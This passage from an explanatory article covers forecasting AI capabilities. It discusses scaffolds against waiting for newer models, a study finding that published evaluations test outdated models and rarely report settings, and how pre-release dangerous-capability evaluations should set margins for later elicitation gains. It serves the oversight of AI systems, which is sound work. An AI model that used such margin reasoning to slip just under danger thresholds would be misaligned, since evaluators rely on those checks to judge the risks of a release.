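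Faster progress strengthens the case for waiting for better models instead of building scaffolds. By the formula above, a scaffold that doubles the time horizon saved seven months of waiting at the old rate of progress, but saves only 3.6 months now. A team that needs four months to build one would do better to wait, if all it wants is a longer horizon. A better scaffold still helps someone who has a task to finish this week, or who can reuse it with the next model.

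The amount of unused capability probably differs by field. It is likely small in programming, where developers train models heavily and compete to build good scaffolds. It may be larger in tasks such as running a shop or using a graphical program, where developers have invested less and success is harder to check. For these tasks, an evaluator can make a cautious estimate by assuming that the model could do as well as it does on programming tasks of similar length. This may greatly overestimate the model's ability, but that is the safer error when judging risk.

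### Published evaluations that lag behind

A forecast also needs a correct starting point, but the one in the academic literature is often out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 that evaluated a model. They compared the models' capabilities using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

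The size of the gap depends on when the models were tested, but only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a date. The researchers had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The lag is therefore real, but the headline figure may overstate how outdated the models were at the time of testing. The gap is wider by the time anyone reads or cites a paper.

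These results are harder to use when papers don't describe the scaffold. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off, and just over half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not find out that the test used a small model with no reasoning, search or other tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices could combine. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80.8%, they multiply the fractions of performance that remain after using an older model, a weaker scaffold, no tools and so on, and get about 12% of the best system's capability. The calculation has the same flaw as multiplying separate scaffold gains, and several of the fractions also include a change of model. The scaffold fraction, 0.53, for example, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 12% is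 an illustration, as they acknowledge, and shouldn't be used to correct a published score.

They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and its settings. They also describe how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studies trends. The institute tracks results across models and elicitation settings, and treats any single benchmark score as a snapshot. A dated series like this is much more useful to a forecaster than a larger number of undated scores.

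### Safety margins

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities before release face a forecasting problem of their own. The model's parameters may stay the same, but users will go on improving its scaffold. A result just below a danger threshold is therefore not enough. If h is the measured time horizon, u the possible measurement error, g the largest plausible gain from later elicitation and H the threshold, the model is below the threshold with a margin only if

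h × u × g < H.

Suppose the threshold is 16 hours, the model scores 4 hours and the measurement could be off by a factor of 2, so the model's true horizon could be 8 hours. If later scaffolds could multiply that by at most 1.5, the model would reach 12 hours and pass by staying below the threshold, but a factor of 2.5 would take it to 20 hours and it would fail. The factor g should cover only gains for this model. If its successors will have their own evaluations, including their expected improvement in g would count it twice.

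The right size for the margin g depends on how the company releases the model. If the model runs only on the company's servers, evaluators can test it again whenever scaffolds improve, so the margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, nobody can recall them, so the margin has to cover every later improvement, including fine-tuning. These improvements can be large. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training gives a gain equivalent to using about ten times the training compute.

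But too large a margin holds back safe, useful models. The small gaps between good coding scaffolds suggest that g can be modest when evaluators have already used a strong scaffold on a task the developer trained for. There is much less reason to assume this for an unfamiliar task that evaluators tested with a simple prompt. Evaluators can reduce the guesswork by giving a separate team a fixed budget to improve the scaffold on the dangerous task. If scores are still rising when the money runs out, the margin should be larger.
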